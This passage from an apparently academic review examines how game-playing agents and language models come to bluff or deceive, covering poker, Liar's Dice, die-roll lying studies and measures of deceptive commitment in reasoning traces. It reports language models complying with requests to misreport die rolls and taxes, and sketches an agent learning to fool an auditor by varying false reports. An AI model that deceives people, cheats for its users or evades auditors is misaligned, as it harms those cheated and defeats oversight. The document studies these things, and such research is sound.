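The forced agent bluffed 60% of the time when it had a skull on top, or in about 15% of all rounds. It won about five more rounds per thousand than an even split would give, a small but statistically significant advantage. When Ditu dropped the requirement for a skull on top, more bluffing led to fewer wins. This makes sense because the opponent has to turn over more cards to reach a skull further down.

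Ditu takes the even scores in the other two pairings as a sign that free agents rarely chose to bluff. A simpler explanation may be that the ban did not stop any bluffs, which would be the case if the full program works like the simplified code printed in the thesis. The thesis describes the ban as lowering any bid above the safe maximum, but that code raises bids below the maximum and allows higher ones.

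The experiment also doesn't show agents learning to deceive, because a rule made them bluff. People who play Skull choose which cards to place, but Ditu's program placed them at random, which added chance to the game. The result is best read as evidence that a well-placed bluff gives a small advantage against an opponent that hasn't learned to counter it. Ditu found no sign that opponents learned to do this within 1,000 rounds.

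### Uncertain or wrong about a hidden king

None of these experiments measured what the opponent believed. In *InfoChess*, Murphy (2026) points out that some of DeepNash's moves look like deliberate bluffs, while others mix capturing pieces with gaining or hiding information in a way that is hard to quantify. Murphy designed a chess-like game without captures, so players compete only for information. On each turn, a player moves one piece to see more of the board, moves their king, and then assigns probabilities totalling 100% to the squares where the enemy king might be. The player's score is the probability they gave the correct square.

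Murphy measures a player's uncertainty by the entropy of this belief. If $q(k)$ is the probability given to square $k$, the entropy is

$$H(q)=-\sum_k q(k)\log q(k).$$

A second measure, cross entropy, is the average of $-\log q(k)$ at the king's true square, and it is high when the belief is wrong. Suppose the king could be on any of four squares. A player who gives each square 25% has an entropy of 2 bits and a surprise of 2 bits on learning the truth. A player who gives one wrong square 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of only 0.24 bits but a surprise of 6.6 bits. The first player doesn't know where the king is, while the second has a false belief, as a victim of deception would.

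Scripted agents that hid their kings left their opponents more uncertain and with lower scores. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, rewarded for the difference in score, outperformed all the scripted ones. An agent's lead in score usually rose and fell with its opponents' uncertainty, which points to concealment. This pattern did not hold in some games against the trained agent, and late in those games its opponents also became worse at predicting what they would see. Murphy suggests that the agent was making moves that went against the predictions of its opponents' belief model.

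That comes closer to deception than hiding does, but the belief model was trained on 10,000 games between two simple agents, one that moved at random and one that tried to see as many squares as possible. Any unfamiliar style of play might have made it less accurate. InfoChess also involves chance, since each king starts on one of four squares at random. An experimenter could remove that chance by letting the players choose the squares.

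### Can a free message fool a sound opponent?

In some games, the only hidden information is the other player's next move. In Matching Pennies, which researchers have given to language models, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point to them if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and both average 0 points.

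If the other player, the sender, announces "I will play heads" before choosing, the message is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't directly change the payoffs. The sender may be lying, but the matcher can ignore the message and toss a coin, which holds the sender to an average payoff of 0 whatever they say or play.

The argument works for any two-player zero-sum game. Let $v$ be the value of the game to the sender without messages. By definition, the receiver has some strategy $y^*$ for which

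$$u(x,y^*)\le v$$

for every strategy $x$ that the sender could use, where $u$ is the sender's average payoff. The receiver can play $y^*$ after every message, so talking cannot earn the sender more than $v$. The sender can also guarantee $v$ by always sending the same message and playing as before. The game is worth the same with or without the talk. The argument still holds if the sender has a private card, because the receiver can ignore claims about cards too.

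In the lecture slides *Deceived while Rational*, Crawford (2019) gives the corresponding result about equilibrium. If the receiver could learn something useful from a message, the receiver would use it to do better. In a game of opposed interests, the sender would then do worse, and so would prefer to send an uninformative message. But Crawford also notes that deception is common in practice and succeeds even in zero-sum games.

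Deception succeeds because some receivers act on the message. Suppose that a share $p$ of matchers believe it, a share $r$ assume that it is a lie and act on the opposite, and the rest toss a coin. A sender who says "heads" and plays tails beats every believer, loses to every doubter and breaks even with the rest, for an average of $p-r$ points per round. A sender who says "heads" and plays heads averages $r-p$. With 30% believers and 10% doubters, lying earns an average of 0.2 points per round, and telling the truth earns the same if the shares are reversed.

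Both kinds of deception appear in Crawford's slides. Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies set up a fake invasion force in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans over-defended Calais while the Allies landed in Normandy. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to scare him off, takes that road, and is caught. An experimenter who counted only false statements would miss Kongming's deception.

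Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, models the D-Day example with some players who reason in limited ways and rational players who know this. In some of the main cases, the rational players exploit the limited ones but nobody fools the rational players. An agent that learns to lie in Matching Pennies may therefore have learned mostly about its opponents' weaknesses. Lying might no longer help it win if it trained against better opponents.

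### Why a bet is harder to ignore

Poker bluffs work on sound opponents because a bet raises the amount they can lose. In a version of Kuhn poker where the first player could say "I have a king" but couldn't bet, the second player would lose one chip by folding and at most one by staying in. They would never fold, so the claim would be useless. With a real bet, a player who stays in with the lower card loses an extra chip, so a player with a queen has a good reason to fold sometimes. The Scout in DeepNash's match posed a similar threat, because the opponent would have lost an 8 by ignoring it if the piece had really been the 10.

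In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) makes the same distinction more generally. A receiver who ignores messages cannot be deceived by them, and no deception occurs in the equilibrium of a game with perfect information. But in zero-sum games where one player has private information and the other observes that player's actions, equilibria in which players randomise are typically deceptive. Sobel counts a message or action as deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than some other available message or action would have. By this definition, the weak signaller in Sahbane and colleagues' example also deceives, because retreating would have revealed the weakness.

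A player can also hide a plan by putting resources into misdirection. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) analyse a game in which an attacker can use some of its resources to mislead a defender. When the defender sees the preparations poorly, the attacker always puts more into the attack than into misdirection. When the defender sees them well, the attacker feints only some of the time, but when it does, it puts more than half of its resources into the feint. Unlike the announcement in Matching Pennies, this deception can be part of an equilibrium.

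### Training an opponent to expect the wrong move

Deception can also build up over many rounds. A pool hustler plays badly until someone agrees to play for money, then starts playing well. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model of deception against an opponent who learns from the past. Both players can see every earlier move, so the deceiver can hide only what they will do next.

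In most of the analysis, the opponent looks at how often the deceiver has played each action in past rounds, then chooses the action that would have earned the most against that record. This would be sensible if the deceiver drew every move from the same probabilities. The deceiver profits by making the record a poor guide to its next move.

To measure the profit, Ahmadi and colleagues compare it with the best that the deceiver could do openly. They call play non-deceptive if it follows a fixed set of probabilities that everyone knows. Over $T$ rounds, the deception bonus is

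$$\max_{a_1,\ldots,a_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)-T\,u(\mathbf a,\mathbf b).$$

The first term is the deceiver's total from the best sequence of moves $a_t$, where $b_t$ is the opponent's response to the record so far. In the second term, $\mathbf a$ is the best set of probabilities to announce and $\mathbf b$ is the opponent's best reply to it.

One of their examples is Matching Pennies with an extra option. The opponent wants to match the deceiver's choice but may also pass, which gives the opponent a tiny reward and the deceiver nothing. The opponent plays heads in the first round, and in later rounds it passes whenever the deceiver has played heads and tails equally often. If the deceiver alternates, starting with tails, the game goes as follows.

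| Round | Opponent | Deceiver | Deceiver's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | heads | tails | 1 |
| **2** | tails | heads | 1 |
| **3** | pass | tails | 0 |
| **4** | tails | heads | 1 |
| **5** | pass | tails | 0 |
| **6** | tails | heads | 1 |

The deceiver then wins about half of all rounds. The best open strategy, announcing a fair coin toss, earns 0 on average, so deception adds about half a point per round. This works only against a quite limited opponent. The one here counts past moves but ignores their order, and an opponent that noticed the alternation could win every round.

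A different example shows why the comparison with open play is needed. The deceiver has a modest move that earns nothing and a greedy move that earns 10 from a trusting opponent but only 1 from a cautious one. The opponent does better by trusting a modest player and being cautious with a greedy one. Playing greedily every round earns 1 per round, because the opponent stays cautious. Alternating between the two moves earns 0 and 10 in turn, an average of 5. Although this looks like luring the opponent in, the deception bonus is close to zero, because a player who openly promised to be modest slightly more than half the time would also win the opponent's trust and earn almost 5 per round.

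In some games, an agent gains nothing from deception. If the opponent has one action that is best whatever the deceiver does, no record of past moves will change the opponent's behaviour.

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in random games, with payoffs drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1 and 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus stayed low in games where both players could gain. It was much larger in zero-sum games, where it also grew with the number of actions. In both kinds of game, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

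They suggest that deception tends to help in competition and gives little advantage where the players could cooperate. That is plausible, but the size of the bonus also depends on how predictable this opponent is. A deceiver with more actions to choose from is more likely to have a very good reply to the opponent's next move. An opponent who played an equilibrium strategy in every round of a zero-sum game would reduce the bonus to zero, just as choosing by coin toss makes the false announcement useless in Matching Pennies. The bonuses also assume that the deceiver plays the best possible sequence of moves, which is hard to compute in general, so a trained agent might gain less.

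The deception bonus does not measure bluffing in poker, because Ahmadi and colleagues count randomising as unpredictability, not deception. They mention Kuhn poker as a case where other researchers disagree. An agent that bluffed with exactly a third of the jacks it was dealt would be following a fixed set of probabilities, so its play would not be deceptive by their definition.

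## What can random outcomes teach that looks like deception?

Dice give a sound player no reason to deceive when both players can see everything. In backgammon and Pig, players take turns and both see every roll. Backward induction finds the best move in every position of such a game by working back from the end.

Let $v(h)$ be what the first player wins on average from position $h$ if both sides play well from there. When the game is over, $v(h)$ is simply the first player's payoff. At any earlier position, it depends on the positions $ha$ that each possible move or roll $a$ would lead to:

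$$v(h)=\begin{cases}\max_a v(ha) & \text{if the first player moves}\\ \min_a v(ha) & \text{if the second player moves}\\ \sum_a p(a)\,v(ha) & \text{if a die decides}\end{cases}$$

In a zero-sum game, the second player does best by picking the lowest value. The die only adds an averaging step to the calculation, which eventually reaches the opening position as long as the game is finite. At every position, at least one move attains the maximum or minimum, so a player who always makes such a move plays perfectly without randomising.

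Neither player can profit from a false impression of the position, because both can work out the same $v(h)$ from the board. This argument applies only when the players are sound and move in turn. In rock-paper-scissors they move at the same time, and a sound player has to randomise. A weak backgammon player might misread an opponent's plans, but such mistakes don't require dice, since a weak chess player might make them too.

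In a game with chance but no hidden information, sound play can still look like a bluff. Suppose two players use the stakes of Kuhn poker with both cards face up, and one more public card will give the player with the lower card an 80% chance of overtaking. If that player bets, the opponent loses 1 by folding and an average of 1.2 by calling, so the opponent folds. The bettor wins 1, compared with an average of 0.6 from checking. In a log that records only who was ahead at the time, this would appear as a weaker hand betting and a stronger hand folding, although both players could see both cards.

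Random-looking play is not a sign of deception either. Samothrakis and colleagues describe bluffing in poker as adding randomness to one's play to make opponents less certain, but an agent may also randomise when it has no opponent. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, simulated an agent that gains by moving between two places and loses by staying put. If it can't sense where it is and has no memory, it does best by choosing left or right at random, for an average reward of 0. If it can remember its last action, it alternates and earns the maximum of 1. They note that an agent that can fully see a fixed environment always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while an agent with a partial view often needs to randomise.

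### A taste for risk

An agent might also bet weak hands because it is risk-seeking. The following result was calculated for ideal players, not observed in trained agents.

Against an equilibrium opponent in private-card Kuhn poker, a first player with a jack averages $-1$ whether they bet or check. Checking always loses 1, while betting wins 1 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, which gives the bet a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 2. An agent with even a slight preference for variance would therefore bet every jack. This agent doesn't care whether anyone believes the bet, and would be equally willing to play a slot machine with the same odds.

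In the blind-card version, the same taste for risk would make the agent bet every hand, because betting doubles the stakes. With open cards, betting the lower card loses exactly 2 against a sound opponent, so a taste for risk gives the agent no reason to bet it. A taste for risk thus raises the rate of betting jacks with private cards but not with open cards, just as hidden information does. An experimenter who compared only the private-card and open-card versions could mistake risk-seeking for bluffing.

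The picture changes if the opponent adapts. Suppose the agent values a choice at its mean plus $\lambda$ times its variance, and the opponent, who cares only about the average, calls with a queen with probability $c$. Betting and checking a jack are equally attractive to the agent when

$$-\tfrac12-\tfrac32c+\lambda\cdot\tfrac94(1-c^2)=-1.$$

With $\lambda=0$ this gives the usual calling rate of 1/3, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the rate rises to about 0.45. But jacks still make up one in four of the agent's bets, because that proportion depends only on the opponent's payoffs, which haven't changed. If both players had fully adapted, the agent's taste for risk would mostly affect how often its opponent called.

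An agent can learn to prefer risk from the way its designers reward it. In Pig, a player with $t$ unbanked points who rolls again gains an average of 20/6 points and loses an average of $t/6$, because a one forfeits the unbanked points. To maximise points, the player should stop at about 20. But if the opponent is almost certain to win on the next turn, stopping almost certainly loses the game, so a player who wants to win should keep rolling. A poker agent rewarded for tournament wins instead of chips would have a similar reason to bet weak hands when it was far behind. This is one reason to equalise variance between the groups in an experiment.

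### Lucky wins and early losses

Agents that learn from experience can also be wrong about which bets pay. Suppose an agent can either take a certain payoff of 0 or make a bet that loses 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The bet is a mistake, but a short run of luck can hide this. If the payoffs follow a bell curve, the chance that the average of $n$ bets comes out positive is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt n}{2}\right),$$

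where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. After 25 bets, about 31% of learners would have made money and might conclude that the bet was worth making. After 400 bets, only about 2% would. Doubling the standard deviation, or halving the average loss, would quadruple the number of bets needed to reach the same 2%.

If an agent got lucky when betting on a weak hand and learned to keep doing it, it would look like it was bluffing. A researcher who trained three or four agents for a short time could easily get one like this. The agent would have learned the wrong odds without learning anything about its opponent's beliefs.

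This calculation assumes that every learner keeps betting whatever happens, but most learners repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that this can make people and organisations look averse to risk even if they aren't. They call this the hot stove effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that learners who overrate an action keep trying it and discover their mistake, but those who underrate it stop trying it and never find out.

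The effect is strong in the same example. Suppose each learner permanently stops taking the bet as soon as its average payoff from it falls below 0.

| Number of bets | Positive average, if all learners keep betting | Still betting, if learners quit when their average turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| **25** | 31% | 6% |
| **100** | 16% | 1% |
| **400** | 2% | under 0.1% |

Quitting early protects these learners from a bad bet, but it would also make them miss a good one. If the bet won 0.2 on average instead of losing 0.2, about 87% of learners would eventually quit, including the 46% who would lose on their first try and quit then.

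Real learning programs usually keep trying actions that look bad, at least occasionally, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Denrell extends the argument to learners that merely try an action less often when they think it is inferior, and finds that their beliefs are still biased.

Luck can raise or lower the number of times an agent bluffs. An agent that never bluffs may have learned not to because its first few bluffs were called, which has nothing to do with honesty. Lucky wins from bluffing might matter more in short training runs, and early losses might matter more in longer ones, depending on how much the agent explores.

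Some methods remove this kind of luck from learning. The basic form of CFR averages over every possible deal, so no agent gets a lucky run of cards. Barfuss and Mann similarly calculate what agents would learn from unlimited experience between updates. In one of their tasks, this calculation closely matched agents that learned from large batches of experience. If an agent still bet weak hands under such a method, its designers could rule out lucky reinforcement as the reason.

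### An unseen die as cover for a lie

A lie about a random outcome is hard to detect when only the liar sees the outcome, because a good result might be luck. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) tested this with students in Zurich. Each student rolled a die in private and reported the number. Reports of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters were not in the room, and they encouraged the students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing on the die could not reveal a lie.

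The 389 students who took part for the first time in the basic version reported the following payoffs.

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of students** | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| **Expected if all were honest** | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

No single report could be proved false, but the totals show how common lying was. Presumably nobody lied to earn nothing, so the 6.4% who reported 0 were honest. Honest students should be spread evenly over the six outcomes, so they made up about six times 6.4%, or 39%, of all students. Reports of 5 were 18.3 percentage points more common than they would have been if everyone had been honest. This excess leaves out students who would have claimed a 5 whatever they rolled but happened to roll a 5, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiply it by 6/5 and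 estimate that at most 22% of students lied to the fullest extent.

The liars therefore had only limited cover. If the dice came up evenly, at least 52% of the students who reported a 5 were lying, as were at least 39% of those who reported a 4. Anyone who knew these figures could discount a high report, but could not show that a particular student had lied.

Someone who lies by reporting a 4 instead of a 5 gives up a franc, perhaps to make the lie more believable. When 41 newcomers guessed what others had reported, 61% did not expect 4s to appear more often than chance would produce, so they would have found a 4 fairly unsuspicious. But a similar share of students claimed 4 francs even when they could return their unclaimed coins in sealed, anonymous envelopes. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that people also want to think of themselves as honest and not greedy.

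Experience made lying more common. Among 111 people who took part twice, the share who reported a 4 or 5 rose from 52% to 77%. The students got no feedback about being caught, so they may have become more confident that their rolls were private. In a version without a die, where 34 people chose how much to take, 85% took the full 5 francs. Many people were evidently more restrained when asked to report a roll honestly, even though nobody could enforce the request.

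No one else ever saw these students' rolls. *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) compared random draws that the experimenter could check with draws that the experimenter could not observe. Participants drew a number, reported any number they liked, and were paid based only on the report. More people told partial lies when the experimenter could not observe the draw. The draw was random either way, so this difference came from hiding the outcome and not from chance. It fits the idea that people tell smaller lies to look honest, since a smaller lie is no more convincing to someone who can look up the truth.

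Whether a false die-roll report is deception depends on why the person makes it. *Incentives and Cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) separates die-roll tasks from games in which a receiver reads a message and decides whether to act on it. In a die-roll task, the experimenter pays whatever the participant reports, so a lie earns the same amount whether or not anyone believes it. Under our working definition, claiming a 5 for the money is a false report but not quite deception, while claiming a 4 to seem honest is closer to deception.

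### Does the die explain the lying?

People become much less honest when they can hand the reporting to a machine, even if the die stays the same. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls for one cent per pip. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others gave instructions to a machine. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

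| How participants gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| **Set a rule for each possible roll** | about 75% |
| **Chose example data to train the machine** | about 50% |
| **Set a dial between accuracy and profit** | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the decline in honesty to plausible deniability. Someone can turn a dial towards profit without having to say "report a six", so the vagueness of the instruction also gives them cover. The rolls were random and private in every group, so the die cannot explain the differences between groups.

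In a further experiment, people gave language models written instructions. When they asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The models were following instructions, so their compliance doesn't show that random outcomes taught them to lie.

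The models also cheated in a task without a die. People earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. The four models carried out about 60% of the instructions to cheat fully, compared with about 95% in the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models respond more cautiously to tax evasion because it is associated with familiar rules. The two tasks also differ in who loses from the lie, so the die may not explain the gap.

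The die would matter most to a learning agent if someone punished the lies they could detect. Suppose an agent reports the total of ten private rolls and earns a cent per pip. Honest totals average 35, with a standard deviation of 5.4. Reporting ten sixes would be an obvious lie, since an honest reporter rolls them only once in about 60 million tries. But an auditor who punished every total above 46 would also punish about 2% of honest reporters. An agent trained against this auditor could learn to report 46 whatever it rolled, for an extra 11 cents on average. This would be deception in the full sense, because it pays only while the auditor mistakes the lie for luck. An auditor who kept records would soon notice that the total was always 46, so the agent would also have to learn to vary its reports.

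An agent can use luck as cover for a lie only when the outcome is both random and hidden. If the auditor could see the rolls, any false total would be obvious. If the rolls were private but not random, the agent could still lie, as a player can about a secretly chosen card, but it could not pass off a suspiciously good result as luck. An experiment that added public dice to one game and secret choices to another would miss this effect, because neither game would contain a random outcome that only one player saw. Liar's Dice combines chance and hidden information, so if an agent learned to lie in that game, it would be wrong to attribute the lying to either one alone.

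### Noise that affects everyone or only one player

Barfuss and Mann's model shows how much can depend on who sees a random event. In one of their simulations, two agents repeatedly face one of two games, each with probability 1/2, and choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the Stag Hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. Each agent gets a signal about which game it is in, but noise sometimes makes the signal wrong.

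When both agents can see perfectly which game they are playing, they learn to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A little noise in both agents' observations makes things worse, because they sometimes mistake a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma and defect there too. Above a certain level of noise, the agents can learn to always cooperate, for an average reward of 5 each, but from other starting points they still learn to defect and earn 0.

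If only one agent has noisy signals, this mutual benefit disappears. With enough noise, that agent learns to cooperate whatever it sees. The well-informed agent cooperates in the Stag Hunt, defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and earns more than 5. The game is chosen at random in the same way as before, so the exploitation comes from the difference in what the agents know.

The two agents can have private information even when their signals are equally noisy. Their errors are independent, so at moderate noise levels each agent has a partly reliable signal that the other can't see. The situation resembles blind-card poker only at the maximum noise level, where the signals are useless.

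Barfuss and Mann did not measure deception, and their agents could not deceive each other in this game. Each agent reacts only to its current signal, and nothing the other agent does can change that signal. The well-informed agent takes advantage of ignorance that it did not cause. To study deception here, a researcher would have to let the informed agent send a message about which game they were in, or let the other agent draw conclusions from the informed agent's past moves.

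They also simulated a zero-sum game based on penalty kicks, in which two agents swap the roles of kicker and keeper. When both could see who had which role, their strategies never settled, and in some cases changed chaotically. When neither could see this, learning became stable and both averaged a payoff of 0. The agents choose sides at the same time, so backward induction does not give them a best move even when they can see their roles. A researcher who compared the two versions at a single point in training might find that the two pairs favoured different sides of the goal only because the strategies of the pair that could see its roles were still changing.

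## How can a bluff be told from a gamble or an honest mistake?

A player can make a false claim as an honest guess, or bluff and turn out to be right. Liar's Dice shows how often this happens. In a two-player game, each player secretly rolls five dice. They then take turns bidding on how many of the ten dice show a given face, and a player can challenge the last bid instead of raising it. Some versions make one face wild, but this example does not.

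Suppose a player bids "two fours", which means that at least two of the ten dice are fours. If the bidder holds one four, the opponent needs at least one more, which has probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac56\right)^5\approx 0.60.$$

If the bidder holds no fours, the opponent needs at least two, which has probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac56\right)^5-5\cdot\tfrac16\left(\tfrac56\right)^4\approx 0.20.$$

The player with one four made a reasonable guess that will be false 40% of the time. The player with no fours made a claim that was probably false, but it will be true 20% of the time. An experimenter who counted false bids as lies and true bids as honest would misjudge both players in those cases.

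These errors would be common. A player is equally likely to roll one four or none. If a player bid "two fours" either way, a third of the false bids would be reasonable guesses, and about a quarter of the true bids would come from a player with no fours.

The experimenter should therefore judge a claim against what the speaker knew. This doesn't settle every case, because a player with no fours may have miscalculated the odds and sincerely thought the bid was probably true.

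### Language models that bid by the odds

Liar's Poker is a similar game with digits instead of dice, which Wall Street traders used to play with the serial numbers on dollar bills. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play a small version in which each player has three digits, each a 1, 2 or 3. Solly learned by self-play, using the same basic method as DeepNash. Over 1,000 hands against each model, it won 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3.

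Both language models chose their bids by estimating how likely each was to be true, and they generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. In this version of the game, a player who holds one 2 and bids "two 2s" is right about 70% of the time. If a model made this bid whenever it could, its claim would be false about 30% of the time, even though it wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

Some three-player games support the view that the models' bids were sincere. When Solly played two copies of o3, one copy won about 15 units per 100 rounds, while the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues think this happened because each copy treated the other's bids as a good guide to the other's digits, so the copies leaked information to each other. Frequent bluffs would have made the bids less informative. These games were preliminary, and both models date from 2025. Later tests in the same paper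 cover newer models, but they measure winnings and the amount of reasoning used, not how often the models bluffed.

Solly's own bluffing is harder to measure. If everyone challenges a player's bid, the rules let that player make one higher bid instead of revealing the digits. Solly did this in about 33% of hands in three-player games, compared with about 8% for each of the expert human players. Dewey and colleagues describe this as bluffing more than the humans did, but they also explain that a player with a strong hand can start with a low bid to find out what the others have, then rebid on their best digit. The rebid rate includes both bluffs and rebids of this kind, so a researcher would have to compare each rebid with the digits Solly was holding to separate them.

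### When is a card weak enough to count as a bluff?

Studies of poker agents often define a bluff by the strength of the bettor's cards. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* uses a game in which each player gets one private card and bets, then the dealer turns up a public card and the players bet again. A private card that matches the public card's rank makes a pair, which beats any unpaired card. If no one has a pair, the higher card wins.

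The study trained two agents against each other for 100,000 games with a 52-card deck, then recorded another 100,000 games. One agent used CFR. The other was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the average reward from each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate.

The study's first measure scores each hand mainly by its rank and counts a raise as a bluff if the score is 32 or lower, which in practice means an unpaired card below a 10. The bluff succeeds if the opponent folds immediately.

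This cut-off is generous, since eight of the thirteen ranks are below a 10. Before the public card appears, a 9 beats more than half of the cards the opponent might hold, so a player who raises with a 9 may just be betting on the better hand. The CFR agent's supposed bluffs were most common with 7s, 8s and 9s, and many of them may have been ordinary bets. *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em* (Začiragić, 2025), an earlier thesis on the same agents, used a six-card deck with two jacks, two queens and two kings, and counted every raise with an unpaired jack or queen as a bluff. But a queen is average before the public card appears, because it beats two of the five remaining cards, ties with one and loses to two.

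The study's stricter measure has two parts. Let $h$ be the hand, $a$ the raise, and $\mu$ the opponent's belief about the hand after seeing the raise. The raise is a bluff if

$$s(h)<\mathbb E_{h'\sim\mu}[s(h')]\quad\text{and}\quad u(h,a)>u(h,a_{\text{passive}}),$$

where $s$ is the strength of a hand, $u$ is the player's expected winnings, and $a_{\text{passive}}$ means checking or calling. In words, the hand is weaker than the raise suggests, and raising is worth more than the passive alternative.

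Including the opponent's belief improves on the simple cut-off, which would still count bluffs if both cards were face up and nobody could be fooled. No raise could meet the first condition then, because the opponent would know the exact hand. But the first condition is easy to meet when cards are hidden. Suppose a player raises only with a queen, king or ace. The queen is weaker than the average card this player raises with, so raising with it is a "bluff" as long as it earns more than calling.

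The researchers approximated this definition because calculating the opponent's full belief would have taken too long. They compared each hand with the average of the hands that had raised in similar situations, and usually required it to be at least half a standard deviation weaker. They also used payoffs instead of expected winnings. If these were the payoffs of single hands, the measure would exclude a sensible bluff that happened to lose and include a foolish one that happened to win, which is the same mistake as judging a Liar's Dice bid by its outcome.

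Both agents bluffed often by either measure, and CFR bluffed more than DQN. The stricter measure counted fewer bluffs in total. The success rates were similar.

| | Simple cut-off | Two-part measure |
|---|---|---|
| **CFR bluffs that made DQN fold** | 36% | 37% |
| **DQN bluffs that made CFR fold** | 34% | 39% |

The study suggests that bluffing is a feature of the game and not of the algorithm, but the success rates are weak evidence for this. An opponent who cannot see the card has to treat strong and weak raises made in the same situation alike. The table therefore mostly shows how often each agent folds to a raise, which may have little to do with how well the other agent bluffs.

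The experiment also had no open-card version, so it cannot show how many of these raises the agents would have made even if their opponent could see the card. This matters because, according to the study, the agents had probably not reached an equilibrium. If one of them still folded too often, the other could profit from raising weak cards without deceiving its opponent.

### Does knowing that a hand is weak make a bet a bluff?

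Language models often write their reasoning before they act, so researchers can look there for evidence of a bluff. *Poker Arena* does this for seven models that played 1,000 hands of Texas Hold'em. It counts a bet or raise as a possible bluff if the model makes it after the first public cards appear and has less than a 35% chance of winning. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judges from the player's reasoning whether the player was aware that the hand was weak.

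This step helps to exclude honest mistakes. If a model bets because it misreads its cards as a flush, its reasoning should show no awareness of weakness. But a gambler, like a bluffer, may know its hand is weak. It might write, "I'm behind, but another heart would give me a flush," and bet for that reason. It would be more useful to ask the judge whether the player was counting on the opponent to fold, and whether the bet would still make sense with the cards face up. Even then, the written reasoning may not be what led to the bet.

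The 35% cut-off also means different things at different points in a game. If four players are still in a hand, their average chance of winning is 25%, so a player with a 30% chance is doing better than average but is still below the cut-off.

Grok 4 got the highest bluffing score, 0.83 out of 1, but from only six bluffs. Four of them made every opponent fold, which is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Success makes up 40% of the score, so luck affects it a lot. *Poker Arena* treats scores based on fewer than 20 bluffs as low-confidence. The formula also includes a term comparing how often a model calls with weak hands to how often it bluffs, which can give a model 0.15 points even if it never bluffs.

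The judge may also be more generous to reasoning that resembles its own. The paper says the judge comes from a model family that was not competing, but GPT-5.4 was one of the seven players.

### Checking the cards against the claim

*The Point of No Return* uses the card game Bluff, in which players try to get rid of their cards by placing them face down and claiming a rank. The opponent can challenge any claim. Labelling a claim as honest or a lie doesn't require a judge, because the label depends only on whether the cards match the claimed rank. A player can always place no cards, which counts as honest, so the rules never force anyone to lie.

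Players can see their own cards, so a false claim in this game can't be a reasonable guess, but it could still be a slip. The model chooses cards by giving their positions in its hand, so one that meant to play a matching card but gave the wrong position would get the same label as a liar. The paper acknowledges that its labels record actions, not intentions. The problem is more obvious in its maze game, where a guide gives directions to an explorer. Any direction off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide chose badly by mistake.

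The researchers also looked for the moment when a model commits to deceiving. They took a model's written reasoning, kept everything up to a certain sentence, and had the model finish it 50 times from that point. The share of endings that were deceptive gives an estimate $\hat p(k)$ for the reasoning up to sentence $k$. They then calculated the change caused by each sentence:

$$\Delta_k=\hat p(k)-\hat p(k-1).$$

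A rise of more than 0.3 in the estimate marks a commitment to deceive. With 50 samples at each point, the standard error of the difference between two points is at most about 0.10, so a single rise above 0.3 is unlikely to be noise. To save computing time, the researchers tested only some sentences, concentrating on the parts of the reasoning where the estimate changed most.

For the card game, they found the following in four fairly small reasoning models.

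| Model | Deceptive plays with a clear commitment | Average position of the first one in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill Llama-8B** | 38.6% | 73% of the way through |
| **R1-Distill Qwen-7B** | 44.4% | 67% |
| **R1-Distill Qwen-14B** | 26.1% | 63% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 39.1% | 55% |

More than half of each model's deceptive plays had no clear moment of commitment. In some, the model may have been likely to deceive from the start, and in others the probability may have risen gradually. The figures don't measure how often the models lie, because the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive plays.

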